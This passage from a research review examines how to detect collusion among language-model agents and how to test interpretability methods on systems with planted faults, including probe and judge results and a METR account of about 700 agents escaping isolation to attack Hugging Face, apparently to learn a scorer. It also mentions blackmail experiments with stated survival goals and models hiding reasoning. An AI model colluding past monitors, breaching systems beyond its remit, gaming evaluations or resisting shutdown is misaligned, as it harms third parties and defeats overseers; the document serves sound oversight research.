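|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

The three statistics that depend only on the probe's scores performed at chance. The two that use the agents' full activations did better, so some signal carried over, but much less than in the move from Core to Stego. Part of the problem may be that a group of only two agents might not include an honest one to compare with a colluder.

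The labels are also less certain than on NARCBench. An agent that accepts work it could not check may be doing its partner a favour or may be careless, and Rose and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which. If carelessness explains most of the 229 rounds, a collusion detector would be right not to flag them, and a low AUROC would be weak evidence that it misses actual collusion.

### Reading and questioning the agents

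Probes need access to activations, which outside investigators often lack. These investigators can still read the agents' messages and question the agents, but researchers disagree about how much this makes up for the complexity of a group.

Najarro and colleagues, who are on the optimistic side, list six sources of evidence about an agent. Three involve its internal workings: which inputs or components affected an output, which concepts appear in the activations, and which circuits carried out the computation. The other three are its behaviour, its answers to questions, and the traces it leaves in its surroundings, such as shared files and tool calls. Researchers can use those traces to describe a group without looking inside any model. In one simulated society, researchers used the agents' stored memories to reconstruct how news spread and friendships formed. An experimenter can also edit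 a shared file and see how the group's behaviour changes.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make a related case for a conversation between one person and one model. They want the model to teach by working out what the person already understands and volunteering what is missing. They do not claim this would expose a dishonest model. Because a conversation may miss important behaviour, they recommend inspecting the model directly when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive.

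Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while changing its activations. A deceptive model then has to give an account that fits what the researchers can observe directly. Investigators can apply the same idea to messages. If the approver's stated reason for paying is that the checker passed the request, an investigator can replace the verdict with a refusal and rerun the approver's decision many times. If the approver pays just as often, the stated reason was probably wrong.

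The case against relying on what agents write is that they often leave out or misstate what matters. Najarro and colleagues themselves cite research on models that hide their reasoning, flatter the user or pretend to share their trainers' aims. On Verdict, Rose and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search the agents' explanations and reflections for any mention of coordination. It found one in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds, so a monitor that relied on such mentions would have missed the other 227.

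This is strong evidence that monitors shouldn't wait for agents to admit to an arrangement, but weaker evidence that the agents were hiding one, since careless agents would have had none to mention. A monitor could still have caught the problem from the text by noticing that an agent had accepted work it couldn't check.

The Stego results support a similar conclusion. Rose and colleagues asked language models to judge from the table talk alone whether two players were colluding, and varied how much the judges knew.

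| Judge and what it received | Collusive sessions flagged, of 20 | Honest sessions flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3, description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples from Core | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description and examples of similar blackjack sessions | 20 | 0 |

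The text contained enough information to identify every collusive session, but only a strong judge that had seen similar cases could use it. The probe was trained on Core, so the fairest comparison is with the judge that saw examples from Core, and that judge missed nearly half of the collusive sessions. The text is therefore most useful to someone who already knows what to look for, and a monitor looking for a new kind of collusion doesn't know that.

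Even if every agent described its own decisions honestly, those descriptions would not explain how the group behaves. At the desk where both agents misread handwritten receipts, each agent could describe its own decision accurately, but neither description would show that the two tend to fail on the same requests. Finding that pattern requires comparing their errors over many runs.

### The Hugging Face investigation

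In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied what the agents did and why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

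The counts deserve more confidence than the motive. Anyone with the records can recount the messages and participating agents, but the motive is an inference, as METR acknowledges by writing "seemed." A plan to study the scorer and a plan to steal the answers could involve many of the same actions, so the actions alone may not show which plan the agents were following.

Messages between agents are probably better evidence of a motive than answers to an investigator, because an agent that wants help has to tell the others roughly what it is trying to do, whereas it can give an investigator any reason. But the goals agents state may not explain their behavior. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments, models often wrote that survival was their goal, yet removing those sentences hardly changed what they did.

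An explanation gains less support from many agents giving it than from the same number of independent statements, because agents that read the same board can pick it up from each other. Suppose 700 agents all give the same reason, and the correlation between any two agents' statements is 0.2. The formula used earlier for repeated runs of one request gives 700 / (1 + 699 × 0.2) ≈ 5, so the 700 statements carry about as much information as 5 independent ones.

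To test more directly why the agents attacked, researchers could repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation and tell some groups of agents exactly how the scorer works. If the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, those groups should attack less often. Researchers could test the rival explanation by giving other groups the answers but no information about the scorer.

Such an experiment may need very many runs. Rose and colleagues simulated one small part of the incident, in which agents could find a request for help on a shared board and post a solution. They ran four copies of GPT-OSS-120B together 1,152 times. At least two agents read the request in 153 of those runs, and only four agents posted a solution in those 153 runs. Four cases are too few to compare conditions, although a more capable model might cooperate more often.

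The researchers also tried their collusion detectors on these runs. Deception Split, which had been at chance on Verdict, did best with an AUROC of 0.74, followed by Activation Alignment at 0.71. Sorted Concatenation fell to 0.65, and the other two were close to chance. These figures are very weak evidence because there were very few positive cases and the probe came from a different model, Qwen3. Qwen3's activations have 5,120 numbers and GPT-OSS's have 2,880. The researchers cut the longer list to match the shorter one, but there is no reason to expect numbers in the same position to represent the same thing in both models. They describe the test as exploratory.

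### Tracing a mechanism from one agent to another

*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) proposes finding the components inside each model that produce a group's behaviour. It is a position paper that sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

One proposal is to measure groups at three levels: the individual agents, the messages between them, and the whole system. Its two main examples are toxic agreement, in which agents repeat and amplify each other's harmful statements, and groupthink, in which pressure to conform leads a group to a decision its members might have rejected alone. In both cases, researchers would use activation patching to find the components responsible, map how information travels between agents, and test their findings with interventions.

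The researchers would record their findings on a "mechanism card" that lists the components and the evidence for them and includes a diagram of how information passes between agents, predictions that others can test, places to intervene, and any validation results. They would then steer the chosen components to check that the behaviour changes, retrain only those components to make the change permanent, and test the altered system for side effects.

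Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined discussion in which two agents drift into excluding a group of people from a forum. An attention head in one agent causes the drift by copying the other agent's last harmful word, and weakening that head's effect stops the drift.

When agents communicate only in text, such a study can have two stages. At the refund desk, a researcher could first change an activation in the checker and record how its messages change. She could then give those messages to the approver and see which of the approver's components respond. Each stage needs many repetitions because both agents sample their words. The number of possible routes also grows quickly with group size. Fifty agents that can all write to each other form 2,450 sender–receiver pairs. Lee and colleagues name scale as an open problem, along with whether a mechanism found in one group would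 also exist in another.

The plan also depends on tools that have worked poorly on a single agent. Aghzal and colleagues could not find a small set of components that explained why one web agent named buttons that weren't on the page. A copying head may be easier to find than the source of a complex decision because it does one simple thing, but nobody has yet shown this in a working group of agents.

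Tracing information between agents would also find nothing if the checker and the approver misread the same receipts because they share a model, since neither agent's mistake depends on the other's message. A researcher could study the mechanism behind the mistake in either agent alone. Before tracing messages, it is worth making the checker err on purpose to see whether the approver's error rate changes.

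## How to test transfer on systems with known causes

An experimenter can test an interpretability method by planting a known cause in a system, such as deliberately making a checker agent err, and seeing whether the method finds it. InterpBench does this for single networks without noise. Testing a claim about several language-model agents requires systems that are more like the target but whose causes are still known.

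### Eight kinds of refund desk

Noise, learned behaviour and several agents can each be present or absent, which makes eight kinds of system. The table describes a refund desk of each kind. Every desk has one of five planted faults: it ignores the year of purchase, misreads the price, accepts any receipt number, overlooks earlier refunds, or relies on the customer's word when the company's records contradict it. The method must identify which fault a desk has, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

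| Noise | Learned behaviour | Several agents | How to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | One script checks each request and decides, using a rule that contains the fault |
| Yes | No | No | The same script, with a random-number generator that switches the fault on in half of runs |
| No | Yes | No | One language model with the fault, on a private machine with a fixed seed |
| No | No | Yes | A checker script with the fault, and an approver script that acts on its verdict |
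| Yes | Yes | No | The single language model, with a new seed for each run |
| Yes | No | Yes | The two scripts, with the random-number generator |
| No | Yes | Yes | Two language models with fixed seeds that take turns in a fixed order, with the fault in the checker |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same two language models, with new seeds for each run |

The experimenter trains the fault into the language models with a few thousand example decisions that contain it. Putting the fault in the instructions would be easier, but a method could then find it from the prompt alone. Training can fail or have side effects, so she has to check the result. For the first fault, she can change only the year on a request and measure how often the decision changes. She should also swap in the model as it was before training and confirm that the wrongful refunds mostly stop.

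These checks show how the model behaves, but not which of its components are responsible, so they can't be used to grade a method that looks for circuits. That would require a model trained to contain a known circuit.

The models without noise should run at the same temperature as the noisy ones, so that the two versions differ only in noise. Even with a fixed seed, an irrelevant one-word change to a request can lead to a substantially different reply. Repeating the tests with several fixed seeds helps separate these chance differences from real effects.

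The experimenter should also give the method the same amount of evidence about each desk, such as 25 runs that ended in a wrongful refund and 25 that did not. Otherwise the method might do worse on language models only because their faults show up less often.

Grading explanations of single runs is harder. Suppose a desk pays wrongful refunds in 40% of runs with the planted fault and 10% without it. By the same reasoning as for Ann's aspirin, the fault caused between 75% and 100% of the wrongful refunds in the runs that had it. A perfect method might therefore correctly blame something else for up to a quarter of them, and be marked wrong if the grader assumes the fault caused them all. Using requests that almost never lead to a wrongful refund without the fault reduces this problem.

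### A failure that appears only in combination

Suppose a researcher tests a program that reads the 50 runs, repeats some with changes, and picks one of the five faults. She tries it on 400 desks of each kind. The table shows invented results for this example, and its last column shows the accuracy she would expect if the losses from each difference added up.

| Differences from the toy system | Accuracy | Expected from single differences |
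|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | |
| Noise | 95% | |
| Learned behaviour | 94% | |
| Several agents | 96% | |
| Noise and learned behaviour | 90% | 91% |
| Noise and several agents | 92% | 93% |
| Learned behaviour and several agents | 91% | 92% |
| All three | 55% | 89% |

No single difference lowers the program's score by more than 4 points, and no pair lowers it by more than 8. The researcher would expect 86% for the full combination after allowing for the single losses and the extra point lost in each pair. The actual score is 31 points lower. With 400 independent desks of each kind, the 95% interval for this extra loss is about 23 to 39 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

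The messages between the agents could produce such a result. Two scripts exchange only the words "pass" and "refuse". Two models with fixed seeds write full sentences, but the checker writes the same message whenever the program reruns the same input. When both models sample their words, almost every repetition gives the approver a new message. The program then has too few comparable runs to separate the effects of its own changes from those of the wording.

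If the researcher had tested only the first and last systems, she would have seen accuracy fall from 98% to 55% without learning why. She might have blamed noise and run more trials, or decided that the program cannot explain language models at all. The other six results show that the program still works when any two of the differences are present. They also suggest that making the checker report its verdict in a fixed form could solve the problem, and she can test this on a ninth kind of desk.

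Testing each difference separately would also have misled her, because from those results she would have expected an accuracy of 89%. A researcher who can build only four systems should probably build the one with all three differences and the three that each lack one, because these help most in diagnosing a failure in the target.

The design also treats each difference as either present or absent, but some, such as the number of agents, vary by degree. Results from a test system with two agents are a poor guide to a group of fifty, so a claim about a large group needs at least one larger test system.

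### Making the test hard to pass by accident

A high score means little if a bad method would probably get one too. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They apply the idea to claims about what language models can do, but it suits claims about methods just as well.

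A small test can easily pass a method that is less accurate than claimed. Suppose a method is claimed to be right at least 80% of the time, and it passes if it gets at least 16 of 20 cases right. If its true accuracy is 75%, it has a 41% chance of passing. With 400 cases and a pass mark of 320, that chance falls to about 1%.

More cases do not help if the method can get the right answers for the wrong reason. One control is to include desks with no planted fault and allow the method to return "none". These desks should still pay some wrongful refunds by chance, or the method could identify them by their lack of errors. Suppose it reports a fault in 20% of them. If 100 of 1,000 desks in real use have a fault, the same rate would produce 180 false alarms among the other 900, and at most 100 alarms would be correct.

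If the method learns from labelled examples, the researcher should also shuffle the labels. She reassigns the faults at random among the desks, so that all runs from one desk get the same new label, and repeats the whole procedure, including training. Accuracy should drop to about 20%. If it stays at 40%, the method has probably learned to recognise individual desks that appear in both the training and the test data, and it could have done the same with the correct labels.

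A third control is a simple baseline that reads only the transcript, such as a classifier that counts words. If the baseline scores 90% and a method that reruns the desk and reads activations scores 92%, the extra access adds little. Planting the cause may have left clues in the text, as it did in one set of runs where Xu and Gao's classifier found every injected error from the wording of single steps.

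Finally, the researcher should keep one system unseen until she has finished developing the method. Each time she adjusts the method after a poor result, she fits it more closely to the systems she already has. Suppose she tests 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on separate sets of 100 cases. The best version will score about 87% by luck. The unseen system should use a different model and task, and ideally another team should have built it. She should test only the final version of the method on it.

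### Why a high AUROC can hide poor recall

Many methods return a score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Recall is the share of real cases that score above that threshold. AUROC measures how often a real case scores higher than a false one, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

Suppose that scores for honest and collusive runs both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and collusive runs score 1.81 higher on average. The AUROC is then 0.90, meaning that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest run 90% of the time. To keep false alarms to 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 above the average honest score. That is 0.52 above the average collusive score, so only 30% of collusive runs reach it. A detector can therefore rank most pairs correctly and still miss most collusion, as the best detector on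 one part of NARCBench did.

Moving to another system can make this worse. If a new prompt format shifts every score by the same amount, the order of the runs and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold is now in the wrong place.

| Scores in the new system | AUROC | Recall at the old threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 30% | 1% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.90 | 6.5% | 0.04% |
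| All higher by 1 | 0.90 | 69% | 9% |

The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing any results from the new system, and report recall and false alarms at that threshold. Choosing the best threshold afterwards requires knowing which runs were collusive, which someone monitoring a real system doesn't know.

She can reasonably make one exception and reset the threshold using target runs she knows to be honest, provided she fixes the procedure in advance. This takes many honest runs, because with only 100, the threshold for 1% false alarms depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores.

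### What simulated societies can teach

Ecologists and social scientists have long used agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals to explain how a population behaves. Such a model can reproduce a known result for the wrong reason. In *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) describe how modellers can guard against this by collecting several patterns, preferably at different scales, and rejecting any model that does not reproduce all of them. A wrong mechanism can easily match one pattern but is less likely to match many.

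Checking extra patterns is useful for real groups of agents, where nobody has planted a cause. Two earlier explanations of the refund desk, independent errors and an approver that relies on the checker, both predict wrongful refunds in 9% of runs. Counting the checker's own errors is enough to rule one of them out. But extra patterns do not always rule out an explanation. With the handwritten receipts, the rates of all four outcomes fitted two explanations, so the experimenter had to intervene.

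Language models have made these simulations more lifelike, but no easier to validate. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language models simulate people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and most of the 35 ran their simulation only once. The field is young, which partly excuses this, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still calls its validation methods "nascent".

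*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, adopts a standard called operational validity, which requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations where people will use it. Some researchers simulated social media to study the effects of ranking algorithms, but tested the simulation by checking whether the agents' posts read like human ones. That check provides little evidence about how an algorithm changes who reacts to whom.

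Researchers could make the same mistake with interpretability by grading explanations on how convincing they sound. In the Diplomacy study, the hypotheses that experts liked best did worst at improving predictions. Explanations can also be consistent without being accurate. A program that always gives the year of purchase as the cause is perfectly consistent but correct for one desk in five. Larooij and Törnberg count tests of internal consistency as checks that a model works as designed, which need not mean that it matches the world.

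Good validation can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one run with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps, takes 100,000 calls to a language model. At OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, that cost $5. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. They put the total at half a million dollars with a more capable model at $100 a run, but 1,000 runs at that price would cost $100,000. An experimenter who needs 50 runs from each of 400 test systems would pay $100,000 even at $5 a run. This is a good reason to keep the test systems small. Half of the eight kinds need no language model.

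Incidental details can also change a result greatly. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave both players the same description of a strategic character, either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the description was a list.

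This gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. The effect also depended on which detail changed. Presenting the record of earlier rounds differently to GPT-5.2 usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

Ye and colleagues measured agents' behavior and did not test any interpretability method. But their result implies that a planted fault might appear under one wording but not another, and that a team testing only one model might never notice. Najarro and colleagues accept a finding from a group of agents only if it still holds when such details change. They also want the builder to state which other systems the results should apply to. Test desks with language models should therefore use several wordings, and models from more than one developer.

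### When planted causes differ from natural ones

The main weakness of this approach is that planted causes may differ from the causes of natural failures. There is already some evidence of this. A classifier that read only the words of a turn detected planted errors far more often than natural ones, and a probe that worked well on agents told to collude did much worse on agents without such instructions.

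Friedman and Duede retell an example from neuroscience in which an artificial stimulus left a mechanism hidden. Weakly electric fish sense objects with an electric field, and adjust the field when another fish's field interferes with it. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. An experimenter who plants only obvious faults may likewise never see how a model handles a subtle one.

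The experimenter's categories may also be wrong. Friedman and Duede cite research on a model that plays the board game Othello, in which probes gave very different results depending on whether the labels referred to black and white or to whose turn it was. The experimenter thought of the five faults at the refund desk herself, so if a real desk fails for a sixth reason, a method that has to choose from her list will give a wrong answer.

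A language model may also have read about the effect that an experiment is meant to produce. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the model may then reproduce the published result, in which case the planted condition is not the cause. Newly invented scenarios reduce this risk.

Several remedies help, but none removes the problem. One is to plant a circumstance that leads to failures instead of planting the behaviour itself. The experimenter could make the purchase database show only the day and month, or reward the approver for speed, without mentioning mistakes to the agents. The software fault that limited the agents' messages in Verdict is a circumstance of this kind. The experimenter can confirm the cause by removing the circumstance and checking that the failures stop. She then knows what led to the failures, but not how the agents reasoned.

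She can also vary how strongly she pushes the model toward the failure. One version of the desk could include an order to ignore the year, another could include a remark that the year rarely matters, and a third could have only a long queue of requests. If a method's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% and then to 70% across these versions, she should expect it to do even worse on failures that nobody induced. Steady accuracy would be some evidence that the method works on natural failures, but not proof.

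The most direct remedy is to test the method on natural failures after confirming their causes by experiment. If a failure recurs in 90% of continuations when the researcher leaves the suspected step unchanged, but in 10% when they correct it, they have good evidence that the step mattered and can add the run to the test.

Testing a method only on failures with confirmed causes favours failures that a single correction can fix, which are probably the easiest to explain. Suppose a researcher confirms the cause of 60 failures out of 200, and the method is right about 54 of them. Its accuracy is 90% on the confirmed failures but could be anywhere from 27% to 97% on all 200, because she does not know how it did on the other 140.

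### Matching claims to evidence

Friedman and Duede accept that a severe test supports conclusions only about the contexts it covers, and they regard the resulting slow progress as a strength. Their approach is safer than assuming that a method will work everywhere, but it requires researchers to state the limits of each claim.

Ye and colleagues propose setting those limits by sorting changes to a system into two groups. Some changes alter the conditions that the claim is about, such as the number of agents. If a method works with 2 agents but fails with 50, the claim is "scope-limited" and holds only for small groups. Other changes, such as using bullets instead of a paragraph, should not matter. If one of those makes the method fail, the result is "implementation-sensitive" and may be weak evidence about the method in general. Their other two verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

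The table applies the same principle to transfer claims. Each row assumes enough independent cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.

| Evidence obtained | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Labels on finished transcripts, with no interventions | The labelled feature often accompanies failure |
| Correct answers on the deterministic toy system | The method can find a correct explanation in favourable conditions |
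| Correct answers with noise, learned behaviour and several agents, one at a time | The method copes with each difference separately |
| Correct answers on all eight kinds of system, without controls | The method's answers match the planted causes, possibly for the wrong reason |
| The same, with every control passed | The method finds planted causes in systems like those tested |
| The same, plus success on an unseen system with a different model and task | The method also finds planted causes in at least one system that played no part in its development |
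| A high AUROC on the target, with no threshold fixed beforehand | Real cases tend to score higher than false ones, but nobody knows how many the detector would catch |
| Correct answers on natural failures in the target, with causes confirmed by intervention | A method claim about the target, limited to failures whose causes an intervention can confirm |
| One explanation that predicts the results of new interventions in both the toy and the target, with the type of alignment fixed beforehand | A mechanism claim, limited to those interventions |
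| A measured change in the target's outcomes after the exact intervention proposed | An action claim, limited to that wording, those models and that mix of requests |
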